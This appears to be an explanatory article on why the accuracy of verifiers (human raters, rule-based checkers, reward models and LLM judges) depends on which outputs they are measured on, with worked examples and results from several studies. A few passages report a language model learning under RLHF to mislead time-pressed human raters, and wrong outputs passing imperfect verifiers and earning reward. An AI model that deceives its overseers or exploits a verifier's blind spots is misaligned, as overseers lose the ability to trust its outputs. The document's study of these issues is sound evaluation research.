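# Why a verifier's accuracy depends on the outputs it is measured on

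## What a verifier's accuracy figure measures

A verifier is a person, program or model that judges whether the output of an AI model is correct or good. The output may be the answer to a mathematics problem, a computer program, a summary or a refusal. The model that produced it is called the generator. Developers rely on verifiers because a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a prompt) produces far more outputs than experts have time to check. People usually report a verifier's quality as a single percentage, as in "this judge is 90% accurate". That percentage is an average over a particular collection of outputs, and the same verifier can have a very different accuracy on another collection.

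### Verifiers and their uses

Human raters are the most familiar verifiers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed raters a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a language model's choice and argument. The raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Other raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. All the raters stated how confident they were that the model was right, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance.

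A rule-based answer checker is a program that compares a final answer with a stored one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reasoning model of that name writes its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule can find and check it. Such rules have to cover every way of writing the same answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of equivalent answers that a rule can fail to match, such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

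A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Developers train it on comparisons: two outputs for the same prompt, with a mark on the better one. In the standard form, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, the scores r₁ and r₂ of two outputs translate into a probability that the first is the better:

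$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the marked comparisons as well as possible. Each probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 88%, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101, so a single score can't be read as "correct" or "wrong" until someone sets a threshold.

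A judge is a language model that is given an output and told to assess it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that write out their reasoning about a solution and finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect". Other judges read two outputs and pick the better one.

People use a verifier's verdicts in several ways. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes judges that rank models, select the best of several outputs to one prompt, and supply the reward in training. Safety benchmarks are one example of ranking. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an ensemble of evaluators decides which responses to adversarial prompts are hazardous, and those decisions become the systems' scores. In robotics, people also use verdicts to choose the demonstrations that enter a robot's training data and to decide at run time whether an action may go ahead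 (*No Free Checker*, 2026).

In reinforcement learning, the generator is called the policy, and it writes several outputs to the same prompt. The verifier gives each output a reward, in the simplest case 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The training algorithm then makes the outputs with above-average reward more probable and the others less probable, and the process repeats with new outputs from the changed policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a common version that subtracts the group's mean reward. If the verifier accepts two outputs out of eight, the mean is 0.25, so each accepted output is 0.75 above the mean and each rejected one is 0.25 below it. The algorithm then usually rescales these differences. Because the calculation uses only the verifier's decisions, a wrong output that the verifier accepts gains as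 much as a right one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is reinforcement learning in which a reward model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps, which are training a language model that can follow questions, collecting preference data for a reward model, and optimizing the language model by sampling outputs and rating them with the reward model.

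### From a pile of outputs to a percentage

To measure a verifier's accuracy, researchers collect outputs, obtain a reference label for each (the verdict they treat as true), run the verifier and count the matches. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two outputs per problem from models of the Qwen and DeepSeek families, 8,000 in all. GPT-4o, another language model, supplied the reference labels. The researchers compared 1,000 of those labels with human judgments and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests the labels are reliable, although they also came from a verifier.

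Every step involves choosing which outputs to include. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 outputs per problem from each of 15 models and kept eight of them, four correct and four wrong where possible. A model that solves a problem 60 times out of 64 therefore contributes as many wrong outputs as correct ones. This balance is useful because a handful of mistakes is too few to measure how well a verifier catches them. But a user of that model would see about 15 correct outputs for each wrong one on that problem.

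A small example shows how the usual measures differ. Suppose a generator makes 100 attempts at a single mathematics problem, of which 60 are correct. A verifier and a human rater separately accept or reject each attempt.

| The attempt is | The verifier | Attempts | Of these, the rater accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | accepts | 54 | 53 |
| correct | rejects | 6 | 4 |
| wrong | accepts | 8 | 6 |
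| wrong | rejects | 32 | 1 |

*Accuracy* is the share of right verdicts: 54 + 32 out of 100, or 86%. The error rate is the remaining 14%.

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. Many papers give the complements, a true negative rate of 80% and a true positive rate of 90%, and some report the average of the two, 85%, as balanced accuracy.

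The *agreement rate* is the share of outputs on which two verifiers give the same verdict. Here the verifier and the rater both accept 59 of the 100 attempts and both reject 33, so their agreement rate is 92%.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the usual measure for reward models. It is the share of pairs, each with one better and one worse output to the same prompt, in which the better output gets the higher score. The definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half. The table holds 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. The verifier orders 1,728 of them correctly and 48 the wrong way round, and ties on 624, which comes to 85%. (That this equals the balanced accuracy is no accident; it always does when the verdicts are only yes or no.)

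Each of these percentages should be compared with a baseline. A verifier that accepted everything would reach 60% accuracy on the table, and 95% on a collection with 95 correct attempts. Accuracy also depends on the test's format. Malik and colleagues ask a reward model to find the one good output among four, where guessing yields 25%, while many earlier benchmarks offer two outputs, where guessing yields 50%. A reward model that places the good output above any given bad one with probability 0.9, independently each time, scores 90% on pairs and about 73% on fours. Malik and colleagues find that models score about 20 points lower on their benchmark than on its predecessor, and part of that drop probably comes from the format.

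Accuracy also doesn't show how the mistakes divide between false acceptances and false rejections. In the table, the 8 false acceptances and 6 false rejections nearly cancel, so using the verifier to score the generator would give a success rate of 62%, when the true rate is 60%. With the same 86% accuracy, the estimate would be 46% if all 14 mistakes were false rejections and 74% if they were all false acceptances. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove more generally that an agreement rate of r is compatible with a bias of 1 − r in either direction, unless the generator's true score rules that out.

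Biases of this size occur in practice. The ensemble in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. If those rates applied unchanged to a system that responds hazardously to 10% of prompts, the ensemble would flag about 42% of its responses. The benchmark's developers warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and they grade systems relative to a fixed reference system.

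Error rates can also mislead when their denominators differ or are left out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker rejected the answer 0.028672 because it expected the equal fraction 448/15625. Over 500 mathematics outputs, that checker made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances, while a judge made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances. The paper reports the judge's rates as 16.2% and 33.6%, each a share of all 500 outputs. Since the judge wrongly rejected 81 outputs, at least 81 were correct and at most 419 were wrong. Its false acceptance rate as defined above, the share of wrong outputs it accepted, was therefore at least 40%. Gupta and Joshi repeat the 33.6% without its denominator, alongside another verifier's rejection rate of 39.2%, which is a share of correct outputs only.

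### Agreement with a rater is not accuracy

In the table, the rater is correct on 90 attempts and the verifier on 86. They agree on 92, including 8 where both make the same mistake. A researcher who used the rater's verdicts as reference labels would report the verifier's accuracy as 92% and count those 8 shared mistakes as correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues give separate names to three quantities: what is actually correct, what hurried raters approve, and the easily computed reward that stands in for the raters during training. For the programming task, they observed that raters mostly tried a few simple tests, so they made the reward accept any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Its verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two human raters. The two-test check therefore tracked the raters better than the full test suite, which defined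 correctness but correlated with the raters at only 0.49.

Many published figures are agreement rates, including the often-quoted 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority preference of three experts 75.3% of the time on 100 samples, and Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9%. These rates are almost equal, but the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are 0.44 and 0.27. They imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Chance agreement rises when the model and the experts both give the same verdict most of the time, which depends partly on which samples the experts were given.

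Raters under time pressure tend to favor the longer or more plausible answer. Researchers can avoid this problem when a question has a checkable answer. Tan and colleagues did so by building 350 pairs of outputs in which one is objectively correct and the other contains an error. No such check exists for the quality of an essay or a research plan, and agreement with careful raters may be the best measure available. In that case, the figure should be reported as agreement with raters rather than as accuracy.

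### The error rate as a weighted average

All of this fits in one formula. Let e(x, y) be the probability that the verifier's verdict on output y to prompt x is wrong. This is the verifier's error function. For a rule-based checker, which returns the same verdict every time, e is either 0 or 1; for a judge that samples its words at random it can lie in between. Let D be the output distribution, so that D(x, y) is the share of the collection made up by that prompt and output. Then

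$$\text{error rate}(V, D) \;=\; \sum_{x,\,y} D(x,y)\; e(x,y)$$

and accuracy is one minus this sum. The verifier V and the reference label together fix e. A new instruction to the judge changes e, and so does a switch from the truth to a rater's opinion as the reference. D contributes only the weights. It changes whenever someone takes prompts from another source, uses another generator or filters the outputs.

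Suppose a verifier errs on 2% of routine outputs and 60% of tricky ones, such as those with a well-hidden mistake. If a share w of the outputs in a collection are tricky and the rest are routine, the verifier's overall error rate is 0.02 + 0.58w.

| Share of tricky outputs | Error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 98% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 92.2% |
| 25% | 16.5% | 83.5% |
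| 50% | 31% | 69% |
| 100% | 60% | 40% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but a tester can get any error rate from 2% to 60% by choosing w. For example, the tester could report that the verifier is "90% accurate" by using a collection in which just under 14% of the outputs are tricky. A reader also cannot tell from the 95.1% figure that tricky outputs exist, because a different verifier that errs on 4.9% of outputs of every kind would have the same accuracy, whatever the mix.

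Real verifiers make errors unevenly across outputs. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide, for 180 short science answers, whether each of ten required elements was present. The judge erred on 4.72% of its 1,800 verdicts. It accepted an absent element 10.4% of the time and rejected a present one 0.1% of the time, and 25 of its 85 errors fell on five of the 130 checklist lines. Slightly more than half of the elements were present. If the two rates stayed the same, the judge would err on about 9.4% of verdicts in a set with one element in ten present, and about 1.1% in a set with nine in ten present.

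Sometimes a benchmark's designers choose the weights. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model in the table Malik and colleagues published, scores 66.3 on following precise instructions and 98.4 on telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones, with its scores in four other domains falling in between. Its overall score is 84.1 because the benchmark weights all six domains equally, though they differ greatly in size. Weighting each domain by its number of prompts would give 88.7 for the same outputs and verdicts.

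### What "held-out" guards against

A verifier's accuracy is often reported on held-out examples, which come from the same source as its training examples but play no part in training. For example, a developer might gather 10,000 comparisons, set 1,000 aside at random, train a reward model on the other 9,000 and test it on the 1,000.

Testing a verifier on held-out examples guards against memorization. A neural network can memorize the right verdicts for its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones, so accuracy on training examples tends to be too high. Accuracy on held-out examples is a fair estimate of accuracy on further examples from the same source. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling and is easy to calculate. At 90% accuracy, 1,000 independent examples give a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, and more examples shrink it.

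Held-out test examples don't show how a verifier will perform on outputs from a different source. A random split gives the test examples the same distribution D as the training examples, so the result holds for that D and may fail for another. "Held-out" can also describe only the prompts. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations and checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations, so there is good reason to consider the prompts new. However, the outputs came mostly from a fixed set of 20 models, which doesn't include generators released later.

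A verifier's measured accuracy can depend heavily on what was held out of its training. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) trained a verifier to tell correct program repairs from incorrect ones, then tested it on incorrect repairs from sources increasingly unlike the training data. The verifier rejected 91% of wrong programs made by operators (procedures for producing faulty variants) used in training, 84% of those made by operators kept out of training, and 79% of variants from a generator excluded from training. It rejected only 74% of wrong repairs that independent systems had produced while trying to fix the code, so its false acceptance rate rose from 9% in the first test to 26% in the last. A developer could honestly call any of the last three rejection rates a held-out result. The programming issues were the same throughout, so their difficulty cannot explain the decline.

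### A figure with two arguments

A verifier's accuracy depends on both the verifier and the distribution of outputs it is measured on, but people report it as if it depended only on the verifier, as in "this judge is 90% accurate." Formal definitions include both. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* writes pairwise accuracy as acc_S(r), where r is the reward model and S is the set of comparisons. Dorner and colleagues write a judge's agreement with the truth as a function of the model being evaluated, and point out that it can differ between evaluated models even when the judge stays the same.

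Careful developers measure a verifier again on different kinds of output. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 verdicts of the judge Gemma-2-27b on HotPotQA, a set of factual questions, and found a false positive rate of 4%, low enough to justify using the judge. The judge turned out to make more mistakes with numbers, and a second check, on 100 verdicts about school mathematics problems, found a rate of 15%, with every error involving units. A hundred verdicts is a small sample, but the first check alone gave no reason to expect the second result.

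Others have mistaken a property of the answers being scored for a property of the judge. Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and measured reliability coefficients, which express how consistently a set of scores separates one answer from another. One coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Yet Zhu found that one of the four judge-evaluation papers closest to his own took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to serve as a judge. The coefficient used in that paper is different, but it also falls when the answers resemble one another.

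It is hardest to specify which outputs a verifier's accuracy figure applies to when the verifier supplies the reward in training, because the output distribution changes as the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all the error rates in the studies they surveyed were measured on a fixed set of outputs.

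## How one verifier's accuracy changes with the outputs it is given

A verifier's accuracy can change by tens of percentage points when the outputs come from a different generator or a harder set of prompts, even if nobody has selected outputs or trained a generator to pass the verifier. Several research groups have measured this by keeping a verifier fixed and changing only what it judged.

### Close and lopsided comparisons

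The often-quoted 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts is an early example. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. The weakest was LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, and the strongest was GPT-4. GPT-4 and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted a tie when its two verdicts conflicted.

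Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time on the first part of the questions, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%. Random verdicts would agree 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them. Excluding ties cut the votes used to calculate GPT-4's agreement with the raters from 1,343 to 859, a drop of more than a third, and presumably removed the closest comparisons.

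Zheng and colleagues also grouped the non-tied votes by the pair of models that wrote the answers. When the two models won about equally often, GPT-4 agreed with the raters about 70% of the time. As the gap in win rates widened, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The 85% is an average over this range, so it depends on which models were compared, in this case six of very unequal quality. When GPT-4 compares two nearly equal models, agreement should be closer to 70%. The raters may account for some of the low agreement on close pairs, because they probably also disagree with each other more often when two answers are about equally good.

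The same paper also compares three judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. GPT-4 agreed with the users 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%, again excluding ties. The researchers then took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the list that added no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in 2. The sample is small, and the researchers built it to expose a weakness, but it shows a large difference between the judges that their similar agreement rates did not.

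GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials on ten mathematics questions, including some questions it could solve when asked separately. It made this mistake in 3 of 20 trials when the prompt included a solution it had already written independently, but changing the prompt in effect makes it a different verifier.

Later benchmarks focus on such cases. On the pairs of correct and flawed outputs that Tan and colleagues built, GPT-4o scored 56.57% overall, against 50% for guessing. Its scores by category ranged from 50.65% to 75.00%. Reward models score roughly 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but this is weaker evidence of the same effect, because the change from two outputs to four could explain most of the drop.

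### The same problems, different generators

In all these comparisons, the prompts and the outputs change together. Zhou and colleagues separated the two. They used each of 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) as both a generator and a verifier. Their 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions, and 901 problems in logic and graduate-level science. Every problem has a known answer, which the researchers used for scoring but did not show to the verifiers.

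The main obstacle was that strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, while weak ones also fail on easy ones. If a verifier catches fewer of a strong generator's mistakes, problem difficulty alone could be the reason. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only problems on which all 15 generators had given at least one wrong answer in 64 attempts. For each problem, they drew one wrong answer per generator at random, so that every generator was represented by the same problems with equal weight. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. They did the same for correct answers, using problems that every generator had solved at least once.

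On the same mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of correct answers whatever the generator, and the rate approached 100% for the strongest generators.

Suppose that half of a generator's answers are correct and that the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones. If its false acceptance rate is 32%, about 74% of the answers it accepts are correct, but if the rate is 83%, only 52% are. That is barely above the 50% of all answers that are correct, so acceptance is then almost no evidence that an answer is correct.

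Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of mistake generators make. In the examples they examined, strong generators made an early error, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it to a well-structured wrong answer. Weak generators contradicted themselves or made slips that a verifier could spot without solving the problem. To test this explanation, they had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic errors in arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These surface errors became less frequent as the generators became more capable.

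This supports the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini is also a verifier. If it too misses more errors in well-written answers, some of the downward trend would appear even if strong generators made as many surface errors as weak ones. This risk is smaller than in ordinary judging, because GPT-4.1-mini was told that the answer was wrong and had to check for only one kind of fault.

Errors in the answer key could also contribute. When the key is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as a mistake, and a verifier that accepts it is marked wrong. Selecting problems that every generator sometimes "fails" would make such cases more common. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct, because the key was incomplete or the matching program missed an equivalent form. But such errors can hardly explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%. If the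 verifier were equally good at catching real mistakes from both generators, about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" answers would have to be correct.

The pattern also held for a larger verifier with 235 billion parameters, for other prompts, and for two "thinking" versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages are of little use for judging current systems, but the comparison between generators is more likely to still apply.

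The generator can even affect which of two verifiers rejects more wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. When the strongest generator in that comparison answered logic and science problems, both verifiers rejected fewer than half of its wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct answers.

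On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, the generator Gemma2-9B initially scored 10.3 percentage points lower than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it marked wrong, the gap was 2.5 points. The filter helped the weaker model more because its mistakes were easier to find.

### Hard problems and false rejections

Problem difficulty had a separate effect, mostly on how the verifiers judged correct answers. Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by the average success rate of the 15 generators. The verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems. Gupta and Joshi quote false rejection rates from this work of 49.0% in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. How often the verifiers rejected wrong answers did not change consistently with difficulty, except in the two "thinking" models, which also caught more mistakes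 on easier problems.

This is likely because these judges often work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are judging. On a hard problem, their own solution is more often wrong, which makes a correct answer look wrong. The researchers checked this with GPT-4o, sampling 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty. On hard problems, 39.1% of its false rejections contained an error in its own solution, so this explanation accounts for a large share of them, but not most.

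A judge that works this way can do worse than chance. Suppose it always gets a certain three-option question wrong and accepts only answers that match its own. It then rejects every correct answer, and it accepts a wrong answer whenever the generator has chosen the same wrong option, which happens half the time if both choose at random among the wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 0% and 50%, or 25%. This score depends on how many options the test offers. With ten, the two would choose the same wrong option only one time in nine, and balanced accuracy would be about 44%. Zhou and colleagues observed scores below 50% on hard problems in the one subject area that included three-option questions, and not in the other two.

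### Judges trained on weaker models' outputs

Many developers train a model specifically to judge outputs instead of prompting a general-purpose one. They train it on outputs from the generators available at the time, but it then has to assess later models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a judge performs when the generators improve, in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*.

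They used olympiad-level mathematics problems and divided the generators into a weaker group, which solved about 25% of the problems per attempt, and a stronger group, which solved about 45%. Each test item paired a correct and a wrong answer from the same generator, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing the better model's style. A judge scored a point only if it chose the correct answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. Random guessing would earn the point 25% of the time.

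The researchers trained three models as judges on about 70,000 examples each, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the judge to imitate verdicts written by GPT-4o that matched the answer key. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of right and wrong verdicts to make the right one more probable. The third method combined the two. The table gives the scores of judges trained on the weaker group's answers, first on new answers from that group and then on answers from the stronger group. None of the test questions appeared in training.

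| Judge | No judge training | Supervised | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 → 27.8 | 46.1 → 41.9 | 39.4 → 33.9 | 58.5 → 55.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 → 29.1 | 45.9 → 41.9 | 56.4 → 54.9 | 56.7 → 53.3 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 → 38.0 | 47.5 → 46.6 | 68.6 → 65.4 | 71.4 → 65.2 |

All nine trained judges did worse on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges do not carry over well to newer generators. But models with no training as judges also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, with an average loss of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. So most of the drop probably comes from the test items and would occur even if the judges' training data were up to date.

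Some of that extra difficulty may come from the questions. A generator contributed a question only if it had produced both a correct and a wrong answer to it. Stronger generators more often get every attempt at an easy question right, so their remaining questions are probably harder. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Singh and colleagues did not restrict the test to questions that all the generators shared.

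The training data still mattered. Judges trained on the stronger group's answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on those answers than judges trained on the weaker group's. Eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger group's answers also scored higher on them than on the weaker group's answers, which reverses the pattern in the table. For example, Mistral-24B with both training methods scored 71.1 on the stronger group and 68.5 on the weaker one. The ranking of outputs by how hard they are to judge therefore depends on the judge.

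Whether the judge had seen the questions in training made an even larger difference. The same Mistral-24B judge scored 81.3 on new answers to questions from its training set, 10 points more than on unfamiliar questions. A test that held out the answers but reused the questions would have overstated the judge's accuracy on new questions by 10 points.

### Rule-based checkers and correct answers

As generators improve, language-model judges let more errors through, while rule-based answer checkers wrongly reject more correct answers. Before using any checker in training, Huang and colleagues tested three common ones on answers from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They report recall, which is one minus the false rejection rate.

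| Checker | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| HuggingFace | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Every column uses the same generator, so the differences come from the prompts and the answers they require. The HuggingFace checker's false rejection rate rises from 5% to 53%. Answers in general science take more varied forms than those in school mathematics, and rules written for numbers and formulas often fail to match them.

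A verifier's recall also depends on which model generated the outputs. Huang and colleagues found that the HuggingFace checker's recall was lower on the two strongest generators they tested, both trained to reason at length, where it averaged 92%, than on weaker ones. They attribute the decline to problems that only the stronger models can solve, whose answers tend to be complicated and therefore harder for a rule to match. Unlike the decline that Zhou and colleagues measured, this one could disappear if the comparison used only problems that every generator had solved. Either way, a developer who switches to a stronger generator would see more false rejections.

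Notation alone can change a verifier's verdict. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four checker configurations, in which the researchers rewrote stored answers in mathematically identical forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. A generator that writes its answers in the form the checker expects would seldom have them rejected for notation, but a small change in its style could lead to such rejections.

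### Why two error rates are not enough

Reporting the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate separately removes one kind of dependence on the outputs. Overall accuracy can change with the proportion of correct outputs, even if the verifier still accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rates as before. The two separate rates don't change, because the false acceptance rate is measured only on wrong outputs and the false rejection rate only on correct ones.

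They still depend on *which* wrong and *which* correct outputs the collection contains. With D for the output distribution and e for the error function, as before, the false acceptance rate is

$$\text{false acceptance rate}(V, D) \;=\; \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\ \text{wrong}} D(x,y)\; e(x,y)}{\sum_{(x,y)\ \text{wrong}} D(x,y)}$$

This is also a weighted average, but only over the wrong outputs. Multiplying all their shares by the same factor doesn't change the average, because the factor cancels, but replacing easily spotted errors with well-hidden ones does.

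Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers with surface errors and 90% of wrong answers that are coherent throughout. If 27.5% of a generator's wrong answers are coherent and the rest have surface errors, the false acceptance rate is 32%. If 91% are coherent, the rate is 83%, even though the verifier still accepts the same share of each type. Zhou and colleagues measured these same two overall rates for Qwen2.5-72B.

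The false rejection rate also depends on the outputs, and in these studies it varied with the difficulty of the problem and the form of the answer. Measuring both error rates on one generator and using them to correct another's scores assumes that the two generators produce the same mixture of errors.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s. They describe a diagnostic test by its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease who test negative. Both can vary with the kind of patients tested, which is called the spectrum effect, although doctors have commonly treated them as fixed because neither depends directly on how many of the patients are sick. For example, a test may detect advanced disease reliably but miss early cases. It may also give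 correct negative results for healthy volunteers but false alarms for people with a similar illness.

The differences can be as large as those between generators. Reviews of diagnostic tests combine many studies of one test in different groups of patients. Within one review, sensitivity or specificity can differ by up to 40 percentage points between the group with the smallest share of sick patients and the group with the largest. One review covers spiral CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. As the share of patients with an embolism rose from 25% to 82%, the scan's estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98%, and its estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

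The share of sick patients can't directly change specificity, which is measured only on patients without the disease. Something else must affect both, and it may be how patients are referred. If doctors send only patients with strong symptoms for a scan, more of those patients will be sick, and the ones who aren't will resemble the sick more closely. The results of Zhou and colleagues follow the same pattern, with correct outputs in place of sick patients and acceptance in place of a positive test. A stronger generator produces a larger share of correct outputs, and its remaining wrong outputs look more like correct ones, so specificity falls while sensitivity changes much less.

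A common reply is that many tests vary little in this way. Across 23 reviews covering 416 studies, the share of sick patients had a statistically significant association with sensitivity or specificity in only eight reviews. Specificity tended to be lower where a larger share of patients were sick, but sensitivity showed no overall trend. Some reviews included as few as ten studies, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even so, the evidence doesn't support assuming a large shift for every test.

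How much accuracy changes depends on the verifier. Mistral-24B lost less than one point on the stronger generators' answers after supervised fine-tuning. The three rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested varied widely in how many correct answers they rejected, but at least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct on every dataset, including general science. Gupta and Joshi report that general-purpose language models lose about 20 points of accuracy as verifiers on hard items, while the best systems lose 8. To find out how much a particular verifier's accuracy changes, a developer has to test it on outputs from several generators and on problems of different difficulty.

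## Which properties belong to the verifier itself

Some properties of a verifier stay the same whatever outputs it judges, while others also depend on the outputs. We can test a property by measuring it again on different outputs, with the same verifier and the same standard for the reference labels. If any change of outputs would shift the value by more than sampling error, the property doesn't belong to the verifier alone. A single unchanged result doesn't prove that it does, because two sets of outputs can give the same value by coincidence.

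A mild swap of the outputs a verifier is measured on changes only the share that are correct. The kinds of outputs and their proportions stay the same within the correct group and within the wrong group. A more severe swap also changes the kinds, for example by replacing arithmetic slips with well-hidden mistakes.

| Property | New share of correct outputs, same kinds | New kinds of outputs |
|---|---|---|
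| Overall accuracy | can change | can change |
| False acceptance and false rejection rates | same | can change |
| Area under the ROC curve | same | can change |
| Latent ability | same if the model holds | same if the model holds |
| Error function | same | same |
| Guarantee for every output | same | same |

### Accuracy, error rates and rankings

Overall accuracy is not a property of the verifier alone, because it changes with the share of outputs that are correct. Flach (2007), in *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis*, writes accuracy as the share of correct items times the rate at which a classifier accepts them, plus the share of wrong items times the rate at which it rejects them. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 70% of wrong ones is 88% accurate when nine outputs in ten are correct, and 72% accurate when one in ten is.

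The measurements on different generators showed that the false acceptance and false rejection rates stay the same under the mild swap but not the severe one. They would stay the same under every swap only if the error function e(x, y) had one value for all wrong outputs and another for all correct ones. Gupta and Joshi call such errors random because they don't depend on the prompt or the output once its correctness is known. They call an error systematic if it depends on some property of the output, such as its format.

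A rule-based checker can't make random errors in this sense, because its error probability on any one output is either 0 or 1. If it accepts 20% of the wrong outputs in a collection, it accepts the same 20% every time. A tester could produce a false acceptance rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by choosing which of those wrong outputs to include.

Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, so their error rates depend on the threshold for acceptance. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve removes this dependence by plotting, for every possible threshold, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts against the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

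The area under the ROC curve depends on which wrong outputs the correct ones are compared with, though not on the share of outputs that are correct. Suppose a correct output outscores a wrong output with a surface error 98% of the time, but outscores a coherent wrong output only 55% of the time. If a quarter of the wrong outputs are coherent and the rest have surface errors, the area is 0.87. If 90% are coherent, it is 0.59. Pairwise accuracy changes for the same reason.

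ROC analysis was popular partly because it seemed to predict how a classifier would perform when the proportions of the classes changed. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on it when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies can change at different rates, or when the class depends causally on the item's attributes. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, distinguished two types of domain. They argued that the warning applies mainly to one type, and that the other includes real problems in which ROC analysis should hold.

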